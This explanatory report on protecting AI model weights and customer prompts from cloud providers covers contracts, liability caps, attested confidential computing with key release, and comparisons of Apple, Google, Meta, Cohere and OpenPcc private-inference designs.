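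The evidence is also old by the time a customer relies on it. Suppose an auditor examines calendar year 2025 and reports at the end of February 2026, and the next report arrives a year later. A customer who consults the current report in mid-February 2027 is reading about tests of events from 13 to 25 months earlier. Providers often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but they write it themselves.

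Customers should read past the opinion on the first pages, because the report also lists the exceptions the auditor found and the controls that customers must operate themselves. It also states whether the auditor examined the provider's suppliers, such as the company that runs the building. If the auditor left that company out, the report does not cover any of its technicians who could open the machines.

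### How a theft would come to light

Google and CoreWeave promise to notify the customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of an incident. Article 33 of the GDPR imposes the same duty on processors, and the hospital then normally has 72 hours from its own discovery to tell the regulator. These duties begin only when someone discovers the incident, so a provider that never finds out that an intruder copied the weights has not broken its promise to notify.

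The clauses work worst when the provider's management is the thief. Management knows about the copying from the start but won't report itself, and it may not even think it has to. Google, for example, defines an incident as a breach of its security that leads to loss of the data or unauthorised access to it. Under a definition like that, a company could argue that a use its own executives approved involved no breach of security. The argument ought to fail where the contract forbids the use, but the customer would first have to find out about the use.

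The customer is most likely to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a regulator, a researcher who finds the flaw, or the sale of the data online. A hospital can improve its chances of detecting one by planting invented patients in its records, with email addresses that appear nowhere else, and watching for messages to those addresses. Developers have a harder time, because a thief who runs stolen weights privately, to study them or to produce training data for another model, may never show them to anybody.

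### What the customer could recover

AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid, in the twelve months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. CoreWeave also uses a twelve-month cap. Take a developer who pays 100,000 dollars a month and loses weights worth 100 million dollars:

- Twelve months of fees: 12 × 100,000 = 1.2 million dollars.
- Share of the loss: 1.2 million ÷ 100 million = 1.2%.

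The AWS terms cap recovery at this 1.2%, and the developer would probably recover less. AWS separately excludes any liability for "the value of your content", lost profits and indirect damage. The weights are the content, so the developer might recover only direct costs, such as the cost of the investigation.

The cap can also be lower than a year's total bill. If the thief took the weights from a storage service that cost 30,000 dollars a year, AWS could argue that only those fees count toward the cap, making it 0.03% of the loss. If the theft happened two months into the contract, the cap would be 200,000 dollars.

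The provider's management cares about the expected cost of stealing the weights. If the developer has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the theft, the figure in Habryka's example, the expected payment under the cap is $120,000, or 0.12% of what the weights are worth.

The cap depends on what the customer spends, not on what it stands to lose. The developer in the example would have to pay 100 million dollars in annual fees for the cap to match the value of its weights. The very largest customers spend that much, but a small company with a valuable model does not.

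A customer who can prove deliberate theft is in a stronger position. AWS's cap does not apply to liability that the law forbids it to limit. New York law governs CoreWeave's general terms, and New York courts generally refuse to enforce a cap that protects a party guilty of intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Weights can also count as a trade secret if their owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. US federal law lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue for its own loss and for the thief's gain, and a court can add up to twice that sum if the theft was wilful and malicious.

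Much of a hospital's loss comes from claims by patients. In one contract, CoreWeave agreed to defend the customer against third-party claims over a security incident and to pay the resulting damages and legal fees, unless the customer caused the incident. A hospital should ask for this clause. It would do much less for the developer, whose main loss doesn't come from third-party claims. The published AWS agreement offers this protection only for intellectual property claims against its services. Google requires customers to agree in advance that Google's security measures are appropriate to the risk, which would make it harder for them to argue otherwise after a data incident.

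### The court order that stopped OpenAI's deletions

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright case against the company. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations, and data sent through its API, within 30 days. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

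OpenAI said the order affected its consumer ChatGPT plans, its Team plan for small businesses, and API customers without a "zero data retention" agreement. Customers with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI did not store their prompts and replies. The order also excluded ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended in September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

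OpenAI does not appear to have broken its contracts by obeying the order. Providers, including Google, generally promise to delete data unless the law requires them to keep it. CoreWeave reserves the right to keep personal data under a court order or subpoena, or as evidence for a lawsuit it expects. The affected customers were not part of the dispute and had little chance to influence the order.

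The case gives customers a reason to prefer a contract that bars the provider from storing their data over one that requires it to delete the data later. A ban on storage still depends on the provider complying, but it leaves much less data that a court could order preserved. The order would also have been far less intrusive if OpenAI had held only encrypted data without the key, though a service that has to read prompts can't easily work that way.

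### What only a contract can cover

Legal orders are one of several risks that technical protection can't remove. AWS promises not to disclose customer content to a government except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order, and to tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it. A customer can also ask the provider to challenge orders that look unlawful and to hand over no more than the law demands, but no provider can promise to disobey a valid order.

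The customer also has to trust the provider to delete the data. The provider can show that it erased one copy, but nobody can show that no other copy exists. If the customer encrypted the data and kept the key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless. For any copies the provider made while the data was readable, the customer can rely only on the contract's deletion clause.

AWS may end its agreement with a customer for any reason on 30 days' notice. The customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its content if it has paid its bills, but not if AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer uses, with exceptions for emergencies and legal problems. A developer that keeps its only copy of the weights with one provider risks losing them, and no reasonable contract would remove that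 risk.

Compensation for an outage is small. CoreWeave pays in credits towards future use, up to half the month's bill however long the machines are down, and treats them as the only remedy for missing its availability target.

The provider may also change owners. AWS can transfer the agreement without the customer's consent if it sells the business, and is then free of its obligations. A customer who judged the original provider harmless could find a competitor running the machines. A negotiated contract can require notice before a change of control and let the customer leave without penalty.

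### Making the provider supply evidence

Under these clauses, the customer has to prove a breach that it probably can't see. A negotiated contract can avoid this problem by requiring the provider to hand over evidence regularly and treating missing evidence as a breach, so the customer doesn't have to prove theft.

For work in a protected environment, the clause can require an attestation at every start and after every software change. Each attestation report must match a list of versions that both sides have approved. The provider will sometimes need to install an urgent security fix, so the clause should set out how the provider adds a new version to the list and how quickly the customer must respond. Without that procedure, the provider will either delay fixes or ask for an exception broad enough to allow any change.

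The clause on logs should cover every administrative login and every physical entry to the machines. The provider should send each record to storage that the customer controls, perhaps within an hour, because someone could later rewrite a log that stays with the provider. Logs are weaker evidence than attestations because the provider writes them, and its management could leave out an entry from the beginning. They are still useful against a rogue administrator, and a customer can explain a false log to a judge more easily than a missing one.

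Each failure to supply evidence needs a consequence that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. The customer might stop sending work and withhold payment until the evidence arrives, and receive a fixed sum for each missing report. Courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum out of all proportion to the probable loss, so the parties should record how they arrived at it. They can tie similar payments to spot-check results. After three failures in a quarter, say, the customer could terminate the contract and recover any fees it paid in advance. The contract can also lift the liability cap for any period in which the provider supplied no evidence.

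To receive availability credits from CoreWeave, a customer must claim within ten days and supply its own log files. If the two sides disagree, CoreWeave decides in good faith from its own records, which the customer may ask to audit. An evidence clause should instead put the burden of proof on the provider and have an independent expert decide disputes. The clause must also override the provider's published terms, because AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version and CoreWeave can do so without notice.

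A hospital or small developer may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large cloud provider, though a specialist provider that wants its business might agree. A firm that buys through an API has to ask the seller, who can require the evidence from the company that hosts the model and pass it on. If the seller has no right to that evidence, a clause in its contract with the firm will not secure it.

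## Running the work in attested hardware and releasing keys only to it

Processors with a protected environment produce the attestations that a customer can demand in a contract. A developer can also make the launch depend on attestation by uploading only encrypted weights and having a key server send the decryption key to a machine only after that machine's attestation matches an agreed policy. The provider then never holds readable weights, as long as the hardware works as its makers describe.

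### How the processor shuts out the operator

AMD and Intel both sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine. AMD calls this feature SEV-SNP and Intel calls it TDX. The *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers by Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, says that programs run normally inside such a "confidential virtual machine". A hospital or developer therefore doesn't have to rewrite its inference software.

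When the virtual machine starts, the processor generates an encryption key for it. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The key never leaves the processor, and the processor destroys it when the virtual machine shuts down. An administrator who copies the memory through the hypervisor gets ciphertext, and so does a technician who pulls out the memory modules.

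Encryption hides the memory but doesn't by itself stop the hypervisor from overwriting it or putting back an older copy. SEV-SNP processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and block writes to a page from anything but its owner. On Intel machines, a small program signed by Intel runs between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and controls changes to the virtual machine's private memory.

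The hypervisor still controls the network, disk and power. The software inside must encrypt whatever it sends out, because the provider carries all its traffic.

The customer also needs to know what software is running in the protected memory, since even a perfectly isolated virtual machine could contain a program that sends the weights to the provider. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the first software that the hypervisor loads into it, and each stage then hashes the next before running it. Together, these hashes are called the measurement. On request, the processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the version of its own firmware and whether debugging is on. AMD and Intel issue certificates that tie the signing keys to genuine chips, so anyone with the certificates can check the report remotely.

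In Amazon's equivalent, Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own hypervisor system signs the report, so the report adds little for a customer who also wants protection from Amazon's management.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Protecting the main processor alone would leave the weights and prompts exposed in the GPU's memory. Protected environments did not reach GPUs until 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely used GPU to have one, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have one too.

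In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host machine from reading the protected part of GPU memory and turns off debugging features that could leak the contents. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and neither the firmware nor the host can access it. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own firmware and settings, much as the main processor does.

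The confidential virtual machine and the GPU then authenticate the connection between them and agree on session keys. They encrypt the data they send across the server's internal wiring, so the host can't read it there either.

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and the GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly over a fast connection called NVLink. On HGX B200 and HGX B300 Blackwell servers, groups of up to eight GPUs encrypt this traffic too. A developer whose model spans several servers needs separate protection for the network between them.

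### One launch, message by message

Suppose a developer wants to run secret weights in a rented data centre. The sequence below follows the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. The one-time challenge comes from a standard by the company OPAQUE, as described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

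Before the launch, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that stays on the key server, and uploads the encrypted weights and the wrapped key to the provider's storage. It also gives the key server a policy listing the measurements of approved software (reference values) and the acceptable firmware versions and settings.

1. **Start.** The provider launches a virtual machine from the agreed software image, and the processor measures it. The image itself contains none of the developer's secrets, so it does not matter if the provider reads it.
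2. **Request.** The program inside generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, for this launch only. It asks the key server for a challenge.
3. **Challenge.** The key server replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
4. **Reports.** The program gives the processor a hash of the challenge and the public key. The processor signs a report that contains this hash alongside the measurement. The program also gives the challenge to the GPU, which signs a report of its own.
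5. **Evidence.** The program sends the key server both reports, the certificates, its public key and the wrapped data key.
6. **Check.** The key server checks that the certificates lead back to AMD or Intel and to NVIDIA, that nobody has revoked them, and that the signatures are valid. It checks that the challenge is the one it issued. It then compares the measurements, firmware versions and settings with the policy.
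7. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key server unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back. The provider's network carries this message but nobody at the provider can open it.
8. **Decryption.** The program recovers the data key with its private key, fetches the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in protected memory. It passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

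Including the public key in the signed report stops the provider from substituting its own. Otherwise, the provider could start an unmodified virtual machine, take the genuine report and send it to the key server with the provider's public key. The measurement would pass the key server's check, and the server would send the data key to the provider.

A provider that replayed last month's report would normally gain nothing, because the server would encrypt the data key with a public key whose private key no longer exists. But if an attacker had found a flaw in last month's software and copied the private key while that machine was running, they could decrypt the data key. Using a new challenge for each launch makes the old report useless even then, and shows that the two reports belong to the same launch.

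### What the attestation covers after the launch

This exchange normally happens once, when the service starts, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The attestation report covers only what the processor had measured by then, so it may omit software loaded later.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this caused trouble in practice. The company sells a protected version of Kubernetes, which many firms use to distribute programs across large numbers of machines. Its version puts a whole machine into one protected environment and later starts separate programs there, in packages called containers. Two groups of containers on the same machine produced the same attestation although they ran different software. If the key server had relied on the launch measurement alone, any program on the machine could have fetched a secret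 meant for another.

Confidential AI gave each program an identity and tied it to the attestation, so the policy can name one exact version of one program, including its startup options. A customer should therefore ask a provider whether its attestation identifies the inference program itself or only the machine on which someone later started it.

### When the measurement does not match

If any check fails, the key server sends no key. The provider still has the encrypted weights, but it can't read or run the model. The developer gets a log entry with the measurement that failed, which may be the first sign that someone altered the software.

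Many mismatches will probably have harmless causes, such as a firmware update the developer has not yet approved. The developer and the provider should therefore complete the contract's approval procedure before the provider updates its machines. Otherwise, a routine restart could take the service down.

The developer also has to delete old reference values from the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could bring back a retired version of the software with a known flaw. The old version still produces a valid attestation, so if the policy still lists it, the key server releases the key and the thief can use the flaw to read the weights. The policy must also reject any environment in debug mode, because an attacker can watch what happens inside it.

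### Who should hold the keys

The key server determines who can read the weights, so whoever controls it can defeat the rest of the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to put it.

The easiest way to release the keys is through the provider's own key management service, which may already be able to check the provider's attestations. This option is also the weakest against the provider, which has physical and network access to the service. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could also find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's policy to allow decryption from anywhere, and download the model, all without breaching the protected environment.

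A developer can instead run the key server on its own machines or with a different provider, so that the first provider can't edit the policy. The developer then has to build the server securely, write correct code for checking attestations and protect the connection over the internet. A mistake in the checking code could do as much damage as a stolen key.

The key server can also run inside a protected environment, generate the key there and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement. It is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage of their own, so an operator may have to keep one running all the time to avoid losing the key.

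Each of these key servers should log every release. For particularly dangerous models, the developer can keep the key server offline and connect it only for a launch. Theft of the encrypted files still matters, since a thief can store them in case the key leaks or the encryption fails.

The provider's key service may be good enough for a developer who is worried only about a careless technician. But a developer whose provider also builds models has little reason to use attested hardware and then leave the key with that provider.

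### Anthropic's design of June 2025

Anthropic described its own design in a short post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanied the longer paper with Pattern Labs. The company called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what features would follow.

A prompt to Claude has to be readable on both the API server, which turns the text into tokens (the numbered fragments that a model processes), and the inference server, which runs the model. The weights have to be readable only on the inference server. In the design, the API server encrypts the prompt again before passing it on, and the inference server handles it in encrypted form.

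Most of the software on the inference server changes often, and Anthropic treats it as untrusted. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and prompts, sends them to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), and encrypts the results before returning them. The untrusted software can only submit work to the loader, which accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed them.

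The loader is small and doesn't depend on the details of any one model, so it rarely has to change. Reviewers can then study it properly, and its reference values stay the same for longer. An intruder who takes over the rest of the inference server can query the model but can't read the weights. Anthropic was also considering a limit on how much data could leave the servers that hold readable weights, and a rule that the loader would run a request only after a safety classifier had signed it.

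Some accelerators that Anthropic used could not support a protected environment, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a workaround. Engineers attach the accelerator to the protected environment on the main processor, for example by letting only that environment's processor cores access it. The data still travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the two companies acknowledge that the approach "is not airtight".

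Anthropic therefore wrote that for the time being it would rely on its compute providers for physical and hypervisor security. The executive in Habryka's scenario would have controlled both. The published design protected well against intruders and Anthropic's own staff, but it still depended on a promise from the provider.

The attestation had a similar dependence. It came from a trusted platform module (TPM), which records a hash of each stage of start-up. On rented virtual machines, the provider normally supplies the TPM as part of its own system.

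Anthropic signs the loader and runs the key server, so it can use the attestation to check that the right software is running. A firm that buys answers from Claude still has to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties would check the code and run independent key servers, which would reduce the firm's reliance on Anthropic. The paper covers only inference. A readable backup of the model left over from training would defeat the arrangement, and for the most dangerous models the paper suggests destroying such copies or training inside a protected environment.

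### Three later designs

Since then, vendors have published designs that use the protection built into NVIDIA's GPUs. They differ mainly in whose secret they guard.

NVIDIA's reference architecture is for developers who let businesses run a secret model on machines the businesses control. For the developer, the business is then in the position of the compute provider. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer ships a locked-down virtual machine image and encrypted weights, and the business or its contractor launches them on approved hardware. The key server releases the key after the attestation check. Any component that handles readable weights, prompts or intermediate results has to run inside the attested environment.

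The buyer also takes a risk, because the developer's software will read its data. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the two sides agree on signed software, approved measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules, without needing to see all of each other's source code. The buyer controls which data goes in and where the results go. NVIDIA concedes that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the developer, flaws in the inference program, or an application that logs prompts. A compromised administrator of the key server could also defeat it. NVIDIA says buyers with high requirements may still want a source review or an outside audit.

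The security company Fortanix has built an implementation, which NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists as validated on a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, with AMD processors. NVIDIA also says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, use its technology to protect weights on customers' premises.

Cohere's encrypted Model Vault mainly guards the customer's prompts. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on AMD or Intel processors, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the attestation, using Intel Trust Authority as the outside verifier. The software connects only if the check succeeds, then encrypts the prompt with a key generated inside the protected environment. Cohere says it never receives the matching private key, so neither Cohere nor the cloud company should be able to read the prompt.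 This suits the hospital, which has no weights to hide, but it is protected only if it or its software supplier runs the check.

OPAQUE, which sells protected computing for AI, released its Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, an open standard that addresses the same problem as NVIDIA's architecture. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the key server releases the key only to infrastructure that meets them. OPAQUE's platform chief told Help Net Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The developer can also withdraw access later, though this probably works best at the next launch, because a program that is already running has the key in its memory.

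| Design | Main secret | Whom it is meant to keep out | What follows a successful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA reference architecture | Weights, and the buyer's data | The operator of the machines | The key server releases the model key |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and replies | The cloud company and Cohere | The customer's software sends the prompt |
| Weight Custody Manifest, as Help Net Security describes it | Weights | Whoever runs the model outside the developer's premises | The key server releases the model key |

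### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE published the manifest as a developer preview, with a Python software kit and 91 public tests. The tests fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All 91 should pass if run today.

The tests check the protocol's logic, such as whether the code rejects evidence that doesn't match. They use synthetic certificates in place of the chip makers' and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the code follows the specification, but checking the machine that will hold the weights requires a separate test on the actual hardware.

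OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let outsiders check that the published program matches its source code, but they don't show that the program is free of flaws. All of these results come from OPAQUE, and the standard is new, so outside experience with it is likely to be limited.

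OPAQUE also acknowledges that it can't detect in software whether a valid signature came from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on such chips, and every design in this section depends on the signing keys staying secret.

### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed. It measured this on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX, running Qwen 3.5, an open Alibaba model with 397 billion weights, in an 8-bit format. The tests used prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, replies of 1,024 tokens, and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

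Confidential mode cost between 1.0% and 7.5% of the throughput, the number of tokens each GPU produced per second:

| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen settings lost 2% or less, so the 98% figure reflects the best results. The unweighted average loss across all fourteen is about 3.9%. The time between tokens changed by similar amounts, at worst 8.1%. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but gives no figures for it in the table.

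An operator who loses 7.5% needs about 8.1% more GPUs (1 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 1.081) to serve the same number of users. For a service with 1,000 GPUs, that is about 81 more, or about 40 more at the average loss. The added cost is noticeable but small compared with the value of a frontier model's weights.

According to NVIDIA, most of the performance loss in inference comes from the extra work of securely submitting each task to the GPU. Workloads with many small tasks therefore lose more performance than those with a few large ones, which is consistent with the smaller losses for long prompts. Encryption also slows data transfer between the main processor and the GPU. This matters little once the model has loaded, unless the program moves a lot of data during each request.

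NVIDIA's test used inference software that its engineers had helped adapt to confidential mode, and a customer with an older version could lose more performance. Both runs took place in a virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out the ordinary overhead of running one. Large AI laboratories often rent whole physical machines, and for them the switch to confidential mode could add that overhead too. The results cover a single model on a single type of server, and NVIDIA sells the product it was testing.

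In a 2025 paper, Chrapek and colleagues independently measured throughput losses of about 4% to 8% on the older H100, which shrank as the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests grew. They also ran models on Intel processors without a GPU and found throughput losses below 10% and delays up to about 20% longer. Their H100 figures are close to NVIDIA's for the newer chips, which makes NVIDIA's results more believable. Customers with sensitive data are unlikely to reject the protection mainly because of the lost speed.

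### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google and Amazon also rent out accelerators of their own design, TPUs and Trainium chips. The protection available on these is less clear than on NVIDIA's GPUs. Anthropic, which runs Claude on both, wrote in June 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It urged chip designers who had not yet added the feature to do so, and gave the H100 as its example of a chip that already had it. This implies that TPUs, Trainium chips or both did not, though Anthropic named neither.

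Both companies have released newer chips since then. Google has also said that it runs some of its own AI features on TPUs in sealed environments, but this doesn't by itself give outside customers an attestation for the TPUs they rent. Amazon's promise about its Nitro machines also covers its Trainium servers, but customers can't check it with a report signed by the accelerator.

A developer considering either chip should ask the provider whether the accelerator has its own signing key, whether it encrypts its link to the main processor, and whether someone other than the provider can verify its report. Until the provider can show all three, the developer should assume it must trust the provider with whatever the accelerator processes.

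A company that runs the same model on NVIDIA GPUs in one data centre and on another accelerator elsewhere has identical weights in both places. elsiejang1 points out that the weights are then only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use, because a thief needs only one copy. If the company can't get attested hardware everywhere, it can keep its most valuable model on the attested machines and offer a less sensitive one on the rest.

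## Checking what software runs inside the protected environment

An attestation gives a customer the hash of the code that the processor loaded, but does not show what that code does. Suppose a hospital's provider writes an inference program that copies every prompt to a file outside the protected environment. The processor measures the program correctly and signs a genuine report. If the provider also supplied the list of approved hashes, the hash matches, so the hospital's software connects and the patient notes end up in the provider's files.

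A developer that runs its own program on rented machines mostly avoids this problem, because it wrote the code and calculated its hash itself. The hospital and the firm that buys through an API send data to a program somebody else wrote.

### What the customer needs besides the hash

The customer, or an expert it trusts, must be able to read the source code. Experts can also examine a compiled program, but they could easily miss a few altered instructions. The review must cover the operating system and start-up settings as well as the inference program, since any of them could leak a prompt.

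The customer then has to know that the published source produced the program on the server. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the tools insert timestamps or pack files in a different order, and even a small difference changes the hash completely. In a reproducible build, engineers use fixed tool versions and remove these variations, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same hash. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research design for private inference, treats a provider's promises about encryption and deletion as "policy claims" until an outsider can reproduce the build.

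A provider could still publish a clean version for reviewers and run a different one for a single customer. To prevent this, every released version must appear in a public log that nobody can edit. The strongest logs use a Merkle tree, the structure behind the commitments in Wang's scheme. Each new root covers all the earlier entries, so outsiders can check that the operator hasn't removed or changed any of them.

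Finally, the customer's client software must refuse to send data to a server whose hash is missing from the log. If the source code isn't available, the customer then knows only that everyone is getting a program from the same public list. That is still useful, because a provider that releases a malicious version leaves lasting evidence.

### How five services compare

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for features on its Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. The comparison also covers Cohere's encrypted Model Vault and OpenPcc, a research prototype run on one server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. This prototype is separate from OpenPCC, an older open-source framework that InfoQ (2025) mentions.

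Cohere and the OpenPcc researchers come closest to giving outsiders everything they need to rebuild the software. Cohere says in its *Security Model* that its build pipeline, start-up policy and inference programs are open source and that the build is reproducible. It makes an exception for some closed firmware and virtual devices from the chip maker and the cloud platform.

Apple publishes the compiled software for its Private Cloud Compute releases but only part of the source code, under a limited-use licence, according to Techstrong IT. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can start a release on an ordinary Mac, run demonstration models on it and modify the software to see how it behaves. However, *OpenPcc* points out that they can't rebuild the software from source.

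In *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), Meta promises compiled programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but hadn't fully achieved them.

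According to *OpenPcc*, Google had published neither source code nor compiled programs. Google relied on an outside review by NCC Group (2025), in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the system. The review excluded both the AMD-based platform that isolates the data and the phone apps that determine whether to send it.

The services also differ in how they use logs. When Apple announced its system, it promised a tamper-proof log and said users' devices would send data only to servers running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Meta sends the hashes of its releases to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs and records them. WhatsApp checks Cloudflare's signature before it sends any messages. Meta says in a footnote that this is "a simple log maintained by a third party" and doesn't use a Merkle tree. Outsiders can fetch the latest entries but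 depend on Cloudflare to keep the history intact.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. The phone, however, checks whether the server holds a secret key, which Google issues to servers that pass its own inspection. Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence in a later release.

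| Service | Source code | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Public log | What the client checks | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Some components | No | Yes | That the software is in the log | The user's device |
| Google | Not published | No | Hashes only | That the server holds a key from Google | Mainly Google |
| Meta | Not published | Not fully | Yes, at Cloudflare | That Cloudflare signed the hash | The WhatsApp app |
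| Cohere | Open, except some platform components | Yes, with the same exception | None described | That the measurement is the expected one | Intel Trust Authority |
| OpenPcc | Open | Yes, by its researchers' account | Yes, in the design | That the measurement matches a published value | Intel Trust Authority, then the client |

*OpenPcc* includes a comparison in which the researchers give their own prototype full marks on all seven properties. Their description of the working client, however, mentions a check on the hash of the firmware but no separate check on the hash of the inference program. If the client checks only what they describe, a provider could add a prompt logger without the client detecting it.

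The customer also has to trust the client software. Apple, Google and Meta write the software at both ends, so any of them could in principle remove the check in an app update. WhatsApp users can switch on a report that records what the app sent, the attestation and Cloudflare's signature, and an expert could compare it with the log, but Meta's app also writes that report. A hospital that uses Cohere's service can inspect the client software or write its own.

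### Choosing the verifier

The verifier is the program or service that checks the attestation. If the party being checked runs the verifier, that party can falsely report that everything is in order.

Google's system comes close to this. Google checks its servers against "internal reference values", and its own Titan security chips anchor the evidence for the TPUs. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent on this point. Its comparison table credits Google with separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but its text argues that Google is both. Google's own account fits the text better, at least for the TPUs. The servers that first receive a request run on AMD processors, which gives that part of the system an outside root of trust.

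Apple is in a similar position in its own data centres, where it designs the chips, issues their certificates and operates the service. It changed this arrangement for the part of the service it began extending to Google's cloud in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and a permanent ledger of all the hardware in use. For any component that could leak data if compromised, the attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker could not defeat it alone. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

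Apple also uses conventional auditors to examine controls that users can't check from their phones. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young reports on the company's controls over the Private Cloud Compute provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026.

Customers can easily overlook a weakness in the virtual TPM that a cloud provider supplies with a rented machine. The virtual TPM is usually a program rather than a physical chip, and a provider that controls the program could make it sign any hash. Running the program inside the protected environment lets the processor measure it, but the customer still needs to know what its code does.

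Stanford researchers designed a private chat prototype that treats the cloud provider as an adversary, but they ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud in a virtual machine that included closed-source code from Azure. Biderman, Narayan and Ré therefore warn in *Mind the Trust Gap* that their demonstration "actually requires trust in Azure". A customer should ask whether the processor itself signs the attestation report and who can read any provider code inside the environment.

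OpenPcc, like Cohere, uses Intel Trust Authority as its outside verifier. This requires little extra trust on an Intel server, where the customer already depends on Intel's processor, but on an AMD server the customer has to trust Intel as well as AMD. Cohere also mentions an optional Intel service that lets customers check the verifier itself.

An independent verifier doesn't help much if the customer accepts poor results. OpenPcc's client accepts a server even when Intel reports the server's platform as out of date, which may mean that it lacks fixes for known flaws. WhatsApp originally made a different mistake with AMD servers by relying on the patch level that the firmware reported about itself, so an attacker with compromised old firmware could claim it was up to date. Trail of Bits says Meta now reads the patch level from AMD's signed certificate.

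Delay isn't a good reason to skip these checks. OpenPcc took about two seconds to collect the evidence and get Intel's result, but the client can reuse that result for up to five minutes. The client's own checks took 1.53 milliseconds per request. If 100 requests share one result from Intel, the total averages about 22 milliseconds per request (2,032 ÷ 100 + 1.53).

### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

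A customer with all the source code and a matching hash could still be exposed, because the software may read settings that the measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that the firm spent 12 weeks on Meta's system and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

In one case, the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have added a setting called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code whenever a program starts. That code could have copied every message without invalidating the attestation. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and rejects dangerous settings by name.

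Another issue was that the hypervisor supplied the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, but the measurement didn't cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read the protected memory, and the operating system would have granted it access. Meta wrote a start-up program that checks the tables, so a change to them now changes the measurement. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the early version of the system did not check the NVIDIA GPUs at all.

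Trail of Bits' full report also describes faults in how Meta's system used the log, including entries that never expired, labels that the system didn't enforce, and a check on private files that could fail silently. A client that ignores labels may accept a program that the log lists for some other purpose.

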